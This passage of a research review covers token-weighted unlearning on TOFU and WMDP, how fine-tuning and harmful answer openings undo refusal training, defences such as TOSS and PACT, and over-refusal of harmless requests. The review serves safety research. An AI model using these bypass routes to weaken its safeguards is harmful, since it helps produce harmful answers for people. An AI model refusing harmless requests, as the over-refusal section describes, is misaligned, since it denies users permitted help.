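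But a model can be uncertain about wording as well as facts. A model that gives similar probabilities to "predominantly", "mostly" and "mainly" has high entropy at that word, even though the word reveals nothing. Yüce and colleagues saw this in an answer about the professions of an author's parents, where ETW put weight on "respectable", "both" and "had". The method also depends on a temperature setting, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Koh and colleagues found that the best setting changed with the size of the forget set.

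### Masking the nouns in the question

If a token states a fact about an author, the model should find it harder to predict when it can't see who the question is about. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, turn this into a score. Their method, TokenUnlearn, masks every noun in the question and measures how much the log-probability of each answer token changes:

Δ(t) = |log p(t, full question) − log p(t, masked question)|

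They rescale this score and the token's entropy to between 0 and 1, then combine them, with Δ counting for 70%. In the "hard" version, the 20% of tokens with the highest combined scores get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. A "soft" version gives every token some weight.

Suppose masking lowers the probability of "Love" from 0.60 to 0.02 and that of "of" from 0.98 to 0.97. The scores are 3.40 and 0.01, as intended. But the answer also repeats the author's name. If the probability of "Aysha" falls from 0.99 to 0.001, its score is 6.90, about twice that of "Love". The name isn't secret, since the question already contains it. It scores high because the formula measures how much a token depends on the question, and a copied word depends on it completely.

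Wu and Zhou also note that their scores may be less accurate when a text expresses facts without explicit nouns, for example through pronouns.

### Labels from a language model

A capable language model can judge which words in an answer reveal the information. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) use ChatGPT-4 to sort the words of each answer into unwanted and general ones. As an alternative, they hide one word at a time and count it as general if DistilBERT, a small language model, predicts it correctly. Both methods set z to 1 for unwanted words and 0 for general ones.

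They first added the ChatGPT-4 labels to negative preference optimisation (NPO), a form of gradient ascent that weakens as a text becomes less probable than it was under the original model. Plain NPO reduced the model's utility score on TOFU from 0.76 to 0.11. With the labels, utility still fell by 74%, to about 0.20. The loss on the general words rose during training even though their weight was 0, so the model was forgetting them too.

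A token weight controls which predictions the forget loss targets, but other predictions can change too. All tokens share the same parameters, so lowering the probability of "Love" can also change how the model predicts "of". Training can also lower the probability of "Love" by raising the raw scores of many other words, which distorts the model's predictions more widely. Zhou and colleagues therefore supplemented the token labels with ordinary training on the general words of the forget text and a forget loss that acts directly on the raw scores of the unwanted words. Together, these preserved most of the model's utility.

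Labelling costs money, and it may mean sending private text to another company's model. If the unlearning is meant to protect someone's privacy, sharing the text partly defeats that purpose.

### Learning the weights from the conflict

Yüce and colleagues define structural tokens as those whose suppression hurts performance on the retain set. They start with a model that does as well as possible on that set. A forget token is forget-specific if the model can also minimize the forget loss on it with almost no harm to retain performance, and structural if suppressing it makes retain performance worse. Suppressing "Love Inspired" after a question about Aysha Al-Hashim doesn't affect answers about other authors, but suppressing "of" would damage answers to almost any question.

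Testing each token this way would take a separate training run per token. Their method, Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), learns all the weights during a single unlearning run. A small scorer turns the token's hidden state h(t) into a weight:

z(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · h(t)))

The numbers in w start at zero, so every token begins with a weight of 0.5. Training alternates between updating the model and the scorer, with one scorer update for every five model updates in the main setting. Two penalties push each weight towards 0 or 1 and hold the average weight near a share the developer chooses. With the model held fixed, the basic objective is lowest when the weight goes to tokens whose forget loss has fallen furthest, and the retain loss keeps pulling structural tokens back up.

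Yüce and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this procedure finds only forget-specific tokens, provided that the conflict cleanly separates them from the other tokens and the chosen share isn't too large. The proof assumes this separation, so it can't show that real text has it. The practical version also uses a slightly different loss.

The scorer has to be trained during unlearning. A scorer trained on the original model failed because that model had memorised the answers and predicted names almost as easily as prepositions. On a 1-billion-parameter model, unlearning with such a scorer removed about half as much as the full method. The confidence and entropy weights have the same problem at the start of training.

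### Agreement with labelled answers

Yüce and colleagues compared the weights directly by ranking the tokens of each TOFU answer by weight and checking the ranking against labels from Zhou and colleagues. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen forget-specific token ranks above a randomly chosen structural one. A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one 50. The table also shows an overall score for unlearning quality when a one-billion-parameter model unlearns 10% of the authors.

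| Source of weights | AUROC | Forget loss | Unlearning quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (WGA) | 33 | Saturated | 41.5 |
| Auxiliary language models | 54 to 63 | Plain | 27.2 |
| Auxiliary n-gram models | 54 to 63 | Plain | 39.7 |
| Every noun in the answer | 67 to 68 | Distillation | 35.4 |
| Entropy (ETW) | 67 to 68 | Plain | 39.4 |
| Importance (SatImp) | 67 to 68 | Saturated | 60.7 |
| ATWU | 75 | Saturated | 78.1 |

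Ranking tokens by confidence gives a score of 33, which is worse than random but still informative. Importance weights rank the tokens in exactly the reverse order, which gives 67, so they add no information about the tokens beyond what confidence already contains.

Koh and colleagues ran a second comparison using the hand labels from Yang and colleagues. Importance scored 66 on the same scale, and entropy scored at least 72. Entropy's lead disappears in the newer comparison by Yüce and colleagues, so the order of the methods in the middle of the table may depend on the labels, the model or the temperature setting. Yüce and colleagues also say that a language model generated the labels they used, so the "true" labels contain that model's mistakes. Neither comparison includes TokenUnlearn.

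Even ATWU puts the wrong token first in about a quarter of the pairs.

### True labels with a poor loss

Unlearning quality, in the last column of the table, doesn't follow AUROC closely. WGA has the worst AUROC but higher unlearning quality than entropy. To find out why, Yüce and colleagues separated the weights from the forget loss.

They measure unlearning quality as forget quality minus retain degradation. GPT-5.4-mini marks the model's answers to several rewordings of each question, with and without related examples in the prompt. For forgotten authors, the highest mark counts, and forget quality is the percentage fall in this mark. Retain degradation is the percentage fall in the average mark for retained authors. For ATWU in the table, the mark for forgotten authors fell from 93.1 to 14.5 (84.4%) and the mark for retained authors fell from 43.0 to 40.3 (6.3%), so unlearning quality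 is 78.1.

Yüce and colleagues then ran the same test with the labels from Zhou and colleagues in place of estimated weights.

| Weights | Forget loss | Forget quality | Retain degradation | Unlearning quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Plain gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| True labels | Saturated | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |
| ATWU | Plain gradient ascent | 31.0 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| ATWU | Saturated | 61.9 | 3.4 | 58.5 |
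| ATWU | Saturated, with the weight also in the exponent | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

With true labels, replacing plain gradient ascent with the saturated loss raised unlearning quality from 39.5 to 86.2. WGA, which applies the saturated loss to every token, scored 41.5, slightly better than plain gradient ascent with true labels. Labels still matter a great deal once the loss is good, since they raised the score from 41.5 to 86.2. Most rows in the earlier table change the weights and the loss together, so comparing them can't show which change helped.

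### Why saturation helps

Plain gradient ascent has no lower limit. As p approaches 0, log p goes to minus infinity, so the model can always lower its total loss by pushing a forgotten token down further, whatever happens to the retain set. The saturated loss multiplies log p by p^β:

forget loss = p^β × log p

This is 0 when p is 1 and approaches 0 again as p approaches 0. Its slope with respect to p is

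p^(β−1) × (β × log p + 1)

The slope is zero when log p = −1/β, or p = e^(−1/β). At that point p^β equals 1/e, so the minimum loss is −1/(eβ).

Yüce and colleagues used β = 7 for ATWU on TOFU, which gives a minimum of −0.053 at a probability of 0.87. For WGA on RWKU they used β = 0.4, which gives a minimum of −0.92 at a probability of 0.08. Reaching the minimum therefore requires much stronger forgetting when the exponent is smaller.

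The figure of 0.87 looks odd, since a model that gives a name an 87% chance has hardly forgotten it. Minimizing the loss as written would even push the probability back up once it fell below 0.87. The strong forgetting in the experiments is easier to explain if p^β is held fixed as a weight at each training step, as Koh and colleagues do when they define WGA. The downward push on the token's raw score is then p^β × (1 − p), which never changes direction.

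| Probability | Push, plain gradient ascent | Push, saturated with β = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0000001 |

Plain gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that the model has already forgotten, while the saturated loss almost stops pushing on them. This protects the rest of the model. It also limits the harm when a structural token is wrongly labeled for unlearning, because the loss soon stops pushing on that token once its probability starts to fall.

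Unlearning should lower the probability of the labelled tokens to the level in a model that never saw the training examples, not to zero. Koh and colleagues measured the average probability that a 1-billion-parameter model gave to the labelled tokens for the authors it was meant to forget. It was 0.957 before unlearning, 0.578 after gradient ascent on every token, and 0.415 after unlearning with ETW. The average was also 0.415 in a model that had never seen those authors.

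### A well-tuned method without token weights

RMU does surprisingly well on TOFU when researchers choose its settings carefully. Yüce and colleagues tuned every method automatically, starting from the settings its inventors recommended. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B after it was trained to forget 10% of the authors in the dataset. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the resulting model's replies to general requests over the original model's, with 50% meaning no difference.

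| Method | Token weights | Forget quality | Retain degradation | Unlearning quality | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training | No | 39.7 | 17.3 | 22.4 | 48.0% |
| SatImp | Yes | 78.6 | 3.0 | 75.6 | 53.5% |
| RMU | No | 87.2 | 1.3 | 85.9 | 50.5% |
| JensUn | No | 98.0 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 11.0% |
| ATWU | Yes | 95.2 | 3.5 | 91.7 | 58.0% |

JensUn, which uses a different measure of distance between predictions, caused the most forgetting, but the model wrote much worse replies afterwards. RMU avoided this problem and did less damage than ATWU to the model's knowledge of the retained authors. ATWU leads RMU by 5.8 points, based on a single run of each method, which is much smaller than its lead over most methods. Earlier studies had reported that RMU did badly on TOFU.

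The difference seems to come from tuning. Yüce and colleagues searched for the best settings and chose layer 4 for RMU. Wu and Zhou applied RMU at layers 14 to 16 of Llama-2-7B, and the model's ability to reproduce answers about retained authors fell from 0.84 to 0.30. With TokenUnlearn's hard selection, it fell to 0.43. Selecting tokens helped, but better settings might have helped more.

ATWU also needs enough text to learn from. When Llama-3.1-8B had to forget only 1% of the authors, ATWU scored 50.0 on unlearning quality, while a preference method that teaches the model to give a different answer scored 70.6. On RWKU, ATWU scored 58.7, ahead of WGA at 51.9 and SatImp at 48.0, but its retain degradation rose to 22.7%. Even with the best of these methods, forgetting real people from paragraphs damages what the model should retain far more than forgetting invented authors does.

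### Results on WMDP

Several of these studies also tried token weights on hazardous knowledge. For WMDP, Wu and Zhou masked the noun phrases in the forget passages because the passages contain no questions to mask. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen-3-8B answered correctly when all tokens were weighted equally and when only the top 20% were selected.

| Treatment | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
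|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 54.3 | 66.3 |
| NPO, all tokens | 42.6 | 28.0 | 57.1 |
| NPO, top 20% | 40.8 | 25.4 | 61.6 |
| RMU, all tokens | 42.4 | 30.2 | 57.5 |
| RMU, top 20% | 42.0 | 26.2 | 62.3 |

Across two models and four forget losses, hard selection lowered the biology score by a further 0.1 to 2.1 points and raised MMLU by 0.6 to 4.8 points. The main benefit is therefore less damage to general capabilities. Soft weighting was less consistent and sometimes did worse than equal weights.

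The baselines again look weak. With equal token weights, RMU lowered Llama-2-7B's MMLU score by 7.6 points and left its biology score at 36.3%. When Li and colleagues introduced RMU, it lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by one point and left its biology score at 31.2%. The models differ, but some of TokenUnlearn's gains may come from correcting poorly tuned unlearning. Wu and Zhou also report only the MMLU average, which can hide a severe drop in the virology score.

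Koh and colleagues compared methods at nearly equal MMLU scores, which is fairer. Each method had lowered a three-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 45% to about 35%, and the biology scores then ranged only from 36.5% to 40.6%. ETW tied for best with a simple list of named entities, which it had clearly beaten on TOFU when forgetting 10% of the authors.

Comparing methods at only one strength of unlearning can also mislead. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, increased the strength in steps and plotted how much general ability three models kept at each level of forgetting. When forgetting was weak, every method kept about 97% to 99%, and the differences between methods were mostly within the variation between runs. Those differences grew as forgetting became stronger. When Qwen3-8B's accuracy on WMDP was near 40%, the best method kept more than 92% of the model's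 general ability, while gradient ascent kept less than 90%.

The best method in those curves selects parts of the network rather than tokens, so the curves don't show how token weights would behave. They do show that a small difference between two methods at one setting is poor evidence of how the methods would compare under stronger forgetting. Even where forgetting was strongest, the models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing.

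### From names to procedures

TOFU is well suited to token weights because a short phrase usually contains the whole answer. *SHRED* (2026) argues that this is typical of unlearning in practice, since people mostly want to remove uncommon names, dates of specific events and new causal relations. These are hard to predict from the rest of the corpus, so their tokens have relatively low probability.

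This is convincing for names and dates, but less so for procedures, where the information may be in the order of steps or the relation between common words. In an instruction to take a tablet before meals, "before" may be the most important word, but a list of nouns would omit it. DistilBERT might predict it correctly and label it general. Entropy would work better if the model gave both "before" and "after" a high probability, but two likely alternatives still produce much less entropy than a dozen possible names.

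Selecting a fixed share of tokens is also a problem when some texts contain nothing hazardous. TokenUnlearn selects 20% of the tokens in every text, a share tuned on TOFU, and ETW's weights average 1 in every text. This does little harm when each text is one answer about a forgotten author. But the WMDP forget set consists of whole papers, and their harmless passages would receive as much total weight as the dangerous ones. ATWU limits the average over the whole forget set, which at least allows some passages to receive less.

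Both comparisons with labelled tokens used TOFU. For biology and cybersecurity, the only evidence is test scores, on which Koh and colleagues found small gains, as did Wu and Zhou. Wu and Zhou didn't test whether further training brings the knowledge back, but they warn that concentrating unlearning on a few tokens may leave traces that such training could exploit.

### Tokens that belong to both groups

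Yüce and colleagues acknowledge that the split between forget-specific and structural tokens may hold only approximately. TOFU has awkward cases, such as an answer stating that an author's father "was an Optometrist". The word "an" is structural by any grammatical rule, but it signals that the next word begins with a vowel sound, which rules out most professions.

A word that spans several tokens also poses a problem. After "Opt", the rest of "Optometrist" is easy to predict, even for a model with no information about the father. ETW therefore puts its weight on the first token. This may be enough to stop the model from producing the word unprompted, but someone who supplies the first token could still get the rest.

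Such cases seem to be common in the study by Koh and colleagues. Their retrained model was trained without the text about the forgotten authors, yet it gave the tokens labelled as informative an average probability of 0.415. A structural token is defined as one the model would predict without training on the text, so many of these tokens are partly structural, and a weight between 0 and 1 describes them better than a label does.

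ATWU's split also depends on the retain set, because a token counts as structural only if suppressing it hurts the model's performance on something in that set. In TOFU, the retained authors have the same kinds of biography as the forgotten ones, so the retain set protects nearly all the shared wording. Researchers who use WMDP often take specialist biology papers as the forget set and general Wikipedia articles as the retain set. A model could lose the vocabulary of a virology textbook and still perform well on most of the Wikipedia articles, so ATWU could treat ordinary scientific terms as forget-specific and remove them along with the hazard.

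## Fine-tuning data and the tokens that weaken refusals

A model's refusal training is easy to undo by accident. Companies such as OpenAI let customers upload their own examples and get back a fine-tuned copy of a model. A customer may only want better summaries, but the copy may also answer harmful requests that the original refused.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer's data contain nothing harmful. A content classifier would then find no hazardous tokens in the data, although training on the data changed how the model responds to harmful requests.

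### Harmless data can weaken refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of only 100 examples, most of them from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They sent the model 520 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 judge the replies. The table shows the share of requests the model fully answered, averaged over five runs.

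| Fine-tuning data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| Alpaca examples that ask for lists | 39.4% |
| Alpaca examples that ask for calculations | 56.3% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |

A list of ideas or a unit conversion contains nothing hazardous, but training on such examples weakened refusals up to six sevenths as much as training on harmful answers. One set of harmless examples weakened refusals slightly more than the harmful answers did, at 71.0%.

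Later findings differ on how much the choice of examples matters. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that random examples did about as much damage as those ranked most or least likely to conflict with safety training. In its tests, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from nearly 0% to as much as 85.7%.

Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. They found that the internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but a signal for complying now grew larger than it. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals. Starting the model's reply with a fixed refusal phrase cut harmful answers by 50% without retraining.

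The damage also depends on the model and the task. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic. On one test, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 7% to 8% when all the training data was harmless, and to 93% when 5% of the examples were harmful. A few harmful examples therefore break refusals much more reliably than harmless data does.

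*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations for the loss of safety. Some concern the data, such as how closely the customer's examples resemble those used in safety training. Others concern the model, such as the finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

### Why the first tokens of an answer matter

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. Starting each of its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that such an opening leads to a refusal, so safety training needs to teach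 little more than the opening.

The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

p(harmful answer) = p(first token) × p(rest of the answer | first token)

Suppose the two factors are 0.5 and 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.2. If safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.4, the probability falls to 0.0004. The model now looks safe, but once something gets it past the first token, it is still as likely to continue as before.

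Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of the safety-trained and base models at each position of a harmful answer, and found by far the largest differences in the first few tokens. They suggest two reasons. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. And in reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely starts a harmful answer, so it gets almost no feedback on what to do once it has started one.

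Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer. That rate fell to 2.8% after further training that included 256 examples in which a refusal could follow a harmful beginning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of safety training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did.

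When safety training is shallow, fine-tuning can quickly undo it. A safety-trained model gives compliant openings a low probability after a harmful request, so the first tokens of each answer in harmful fine-tuning data have the highest loss and produce the largest updates. After six training steps on such data, the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

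Harmless data may act on the same tokens more weakly. He and colleagues conjecture that the lists and calculations in their fine-tuning data shifted the model's openings from an apology towards something like a first numbered step.

### Protecting the first five tokens

If the first tokens matter this much, a provider could limit how far fine-tuning changes them. Qi and colleagues do this with a token weight that shrinks as the model moves away from its original predictions:

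w(t) = 2 / (1 + exp(−βₜ × [log p₀(t) − log p(t)]))

Here p₀ is the probability the original model gave the token and p is its current probability. When fine-tuning starts, p equals p₀, so every weight is 1. The constant βₜ sets how quickly the weight falls as p rises, and is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If fine-tuning doubles a token's probability, its weight falls to 0.40 at the third position but only to 0.97 at the tenth.

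The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The task score measures overlap with a reference answer for summaries and database queries, and accuracy for maths.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful requests answered, ordinary → constrained | Task score, ordinary → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% → 4.6% | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% → 3.2% | 99.1 → 98.5 |
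| School maths problems | 3.3% → 2.0% | 41.7 → 37.4 |

Other researchers found that this constraint hurt performance more, especially in maths. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter model reached 8.0% accuracy on school maths with the constraint and 35.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy stayed at its pre-fine-tuning level of 56%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 82%. However, the constraint did not reduce accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

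Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, tried the simpler rule of masking the first five tokens of every answer. The resulting model was safer than one fine-tuned in the ordinary way but did worse at the task it was meant to learn.

In harmless data, the opening tokens often contain much of what the customer wants to teach, as a short answer shows. One training example is a reading-comprehension question about driving in winter, with the answer "D: advise people about safe driving in winter". The first token, "D", answers the question. The rule masks the first five tokens, so the model learns mostly how to finish a sentence.

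### How TOSS scores a token

The fixed rule also misses tokens further into an answer. Li and colleagues measured, at each position, whether fine-tuning had moved the model away from its safe original and towards a model they had deliberately trained on harmful answers:

shift(t) = D(fine-tuned, safe original) − D(fine-tuned, harmful model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one model's predicted probabilities differ from another's. The divergence was largest in the first few tokens, but some later positions, such as the seventh, also had large values. The tokens there included words for harmful things, such as "crime", and words that looked innocent.

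Their method, TOSS (token-level data selection for safe LLM fine-tuning), replaces the fixed rule with a score for every answer token. It uses two reference models, both fine-tuned from the same safe model. One learns from harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other from good examples of the customer's kind of task. The score is the difference between their losses:

score = loss under the task model − loss under the harmful model

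Suppose a harmless answer about baking bread begins with "Sure". The task model gives this token a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 2.996, and the harmful model gives it 0.30, for a loss of 1.204. The score is the difference, 1.792, which is high because harmful answers in the reference data often begin with "Sure". If both models gave the token the same probability, the score would be 0.

Comparing each reference model with the safe original also splits the score into two parts. If the original gave "Sure" a probability of 0.10, its loss would be 2.30. The task model's loss is 0.69 higher and the harmful model's is 1.10 lower, and these two differences add up to the score of 1.79. A token can therefore score highly because it resembles harmful answers, because it is unusual for the task, or for both reasons.

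Selective Unlearning also compares two auxiliary models, but it doesn't account for which one assigns the token a higher probability. TOSS has to, because a token that only the task model predicts well is one the customer wants to keep.

TOSS ranks all the answer tokens in the dataset together and masks the 10% with the highest scores during fine-tuning.

A more elaborate version, TOSS-Pro, first improves the harmful model. It finds the customer's examples that contain the highest-scoring tokens, adds them to the harmful training data, trains the harmful model further and scores the tokens again. The main experiments used two rounds of this process.

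### Results against SEAL

The customer's dataset in the main test had about 90,000 ordinary instruction-answer pairs from SlimOrca, a public collection, and 22,000 harmful pairs that Anthropic had collected to test its models. About a fifth of the pairs were harmful. The main comparison was with SEAL, which learns to rank whole examples and drops the worst. SEAL removed 10% of the examples, while the method being tested removed 10% of the tokens.

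GPT-4o compared each model's replies with those of a model trained on the full dataset. A win rate of 50% means no difference. HH and HEx-PHI are collections of harmful requests, and SlimOrca tests performance on ordinary tasks.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: HH | Llama-3-8B: HEx-PHI | Llama-3-8B: SlimOrca | Llama-2-7B: HH | Llama-2-7B: HEx-PHI | Llama-2-7B: SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens masked | 52.5 | 65.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
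| SEAL | 58.2 | 68.8 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| TOSS | 88.8 | 87.5 | 68.4 | 83.2 | 69.9 | 57.3 |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.9 | 93.8 | 68.9 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 60.7 |

TOSS beat SEAL on every test, including those of usefulness. The tokens it selected for Llama-3-8B also worked for two smaller Llama models that use the same tokenizer, though with smaller gains. A provider could therefore score a dataset once and use the result for several models.

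SEAL and TOSS differ in both how they score data and the unit they remove, so Li and colleagues also changed one part of TOSS at a time, on Llama-3-8B. One variant, which dropped the examples with the highest average token scores, did substantially worse than masking individual tokens. This is better evidence for working with tokens than the comparison with SEAL is, because both versions of TOSS used the same token scores.

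Another variant masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens within each example instead of across the whole dataset, and was much less safe. Suppose a harmful answer and a harmless one each have 100 tokens, and 20 tokens in the harmful answer have high scores. Masking the top 10% of all 200 tokens covers those 20. Masking the top 10% of each answer leaves ten of them in training and masks ten tokens in the harmless answer instead. In the real data, TOSS masked a far larger share of tokens in harmful examples, and almost none in many harmless ones.

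Both reference models were necessary. Using only the harmful model improved safety but sharply reduced usefulness, because many words that are likely in harmful answers are likely in any answer. Using only the task model improved usefulness but not safety.

### What the win rates leave out

A win rate measures how often a judge preferred one reply, but not how good either reply was. The dataset had badly damaged the comparison model, so a reply could be safer than that model's and still be harmful. Li and colleagues also report two absolute measures, which the table shows for Llama-3-8B on HEx-PHI. Harmfulness scores run from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst.

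| Method | Win rate | Replies without a refusal phrase | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.0% | 87.0% | 4.18 |
| Random tokens masked | 65.0% | 82.7% | 3.52 |
| SEAL | 68.8% | 73.9% | 3.02 |
| TOSS | 87.5% | 54.5% | 2.72 |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.8% | 43.6% | 2.09 |

TOSS still outperforms SEAL, but by only 0.3 points on the harmfulness scale. More than half of the TOSS model's replies contained no refusal phrase. This figure probably overstates the danger, because some replies refused in other words, for example in the tone of a parent speaking to a small child. Even so, TOSS reduced the damage from this dataset but did not come close to preventing it.

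SEAL may also be a weak baseline. *Shape it Up!* compared it with a filter that drops every example a guard model (a classifier for unsafe requests and replies) flags as harmful. The training data was a mixture of maths problems, harmful examples and safe examples. After guard-model filtering, 83.3% of replies to HEx-PHI requests were safe, compared with 13.0% after SEAL, and maths accuracy was about the same. SEAL used the safe examples only to train its ranking, which accounts for some of the gap. But the TOSS experiments did not include a guard-model filter, and such a filter might have caught most of the 22,000 openly harmful pairs.

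*Shape it Up!* mainly contributes another way to weight tokens. The method divides each answer into short stretches of tokens. A guard model estimates how safe the answer is up to the end of each stretch, and this estimate becomes the weight of the ordinary loss on that stretch. Where the estimate is low, training instead holds the model close to its original predictions. On the mixed dataset, 86.1% of replies were safe, slightly more than with filtering. With a guard model that missed more of the harmful examples, safety fell by 3.8 points, compared with 22.9 for filtering.

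TOSS looks least impressive on harmless data that weakens refusals, a problem that helped to motivate it. For one test, Li and colleagues built a dataset that had no openly harmful examples but included some of the harmless ones that He and colleagues had found to weaken refusals. On HEx-PHI, TOSS had a win rate of 55.8% and SEAL 55.6%. TOSS did better on HH, at 57.6% against 51.8%, and on ordinary tasks, at 60.6% against 52.4%. There is good evidence that TOSS can clean a dataset with many harmful answers in it, but little evidence that it can find what makes harmless data damaging.

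### How much depends on the reference data

The scores are only as good as the two reference models. The harmful model was trained on Anthropic's test conversations, the same source as the harmful pairs in the customer's dataset. The task model was trained on OpenOrca, the larger collection that SlimOrca comes from. A real provider would rarely have reference data that match a customer's so closely.

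TOSS got worse when Li and colleagues trained its harmful reference model on fewer examples. On Llama-2-7B, its win rate on HEx-PHI was about 70% with 1,300 harmful examples, 56.0% with 1,000 and 43.8% with 500. The last figure is below 50%, so masking tokens with a poor reference model was worse than masking none.

TOSS-Pro largely solved this problem, with win rates of about 74% in all three cases. But it improves the harmful model with examples from the customer's own dataset, which in this test contained thousands of harmful answers. It might gain little from a dataset with very few harmful answers.

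In another test, the harmful model's training data contained no privacy violations, but some were added to the customer's dataset. TOSS still reduced the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 87.6% to 53.0%. This suggests the scores work to some extent on unfamiliar kinds of harm, though the test requests covered many kinds besides privacy.

### High scores for innocent words

The masked tokens include words linked to the harmful request and others with no harmful content. A high score on an ordinary word is hard to interpret, as is a high influence estimate. The word may make refusals less likely, or it may just be part of the style of the harmful reference data or a word that the task model happened to predict badly. The experiments show that masking the whole selection helps, but not which of the masked tokens were responsible.

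TOSS masks a fixed 10% of the tokens even if the dataset contains nothing harmful, which adds to the uncertainty. This need not hurt the model, since some tokens teach it little. *Token Cleaning* describes removing uninformative tokens purely to improve performance, which may partly explain why TOSS raised usefulness. But *ssToken* points out that selecting tokens by loss alone can discard words that matter to the meaning.

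Wang and colleagues' method, PACT, looks for the tokens a model needs in order to refuse, and doesn't judge the customer's tokens. They compared a safety-trained model with its base version on harmful requests and took the 50 tokens whose probability rose most with safety training. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "provide" and a comma. Raising the scores of these 50 tokens in the base model cut harmful replies from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. The test used only harmful requests, so it didn't measure how many harmless ones the model would also have refused.

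During fine-tuning, PACT keeps the probabilities of these 50 tokens close to the original model's and lets the others change freely. With 10% harmful data in the news-sorting task, the model answered 13.5% of harmful requests, compared with 95.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy fell from 89.9% to 89.1%. A provider can apply PACT without deciding which of the customer's tokens are dangerous, but it protects only refusals that use the expected words.

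## How refusal training attaches refusal to harmless words

Refusal training can teach a model to refuse ordinary requests that share harmless wording with harmful ones. In training, a refusal follows the whole harmful request, including its polite opening and any everyday objects it mentions, so these parts can also become refusal triggers.

### The filing cabinet

Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and keep the rest. For example, one request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office, and the stripped version asked how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They repeated the removal whenever GPT-4o would not answer the stripped version.

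They then rewrote each stripped request at three levels of distance from the original. Level 1 changes only the wording, level 2 may drop one detail, and level 3 may drop several. The level 3 version no longer mentions the cabinet and is only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The model was an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything. Refusal training minimised a weighted sum:

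loss = α × (loss on refusals to harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless requests)

The table shows the percentage of requests the model refused.

| Request | Before training | Refusals only (α = 1) | Benign data mixed in (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped of its harmful part | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 |
| Level 1 | 3.23 | 100.00 | 70.56 |
| Level 2 | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Level 3 | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

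The middle column is weak evidence that the model tied refusal to particular words, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse everything. The last column is more informative, because refusals became less common as the requests became less similar to the training data, which is what we would expect if the model had tied refusal to the requests' content. But the model still refused 45% of vague questions about harmless things, so some of the refusals probably came from a general tendency to refuse.

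Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern inside Llama 2. After refusal training, the model's hidden states for everyday requests were closer to its hidden states for the stripped requests when it refused than when it answered.

### Tests made of harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal with requests that sound dangerous but aren't. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 such questions by hand. They cover ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe questions that differ from the safe ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) is paired with one about killing a person.

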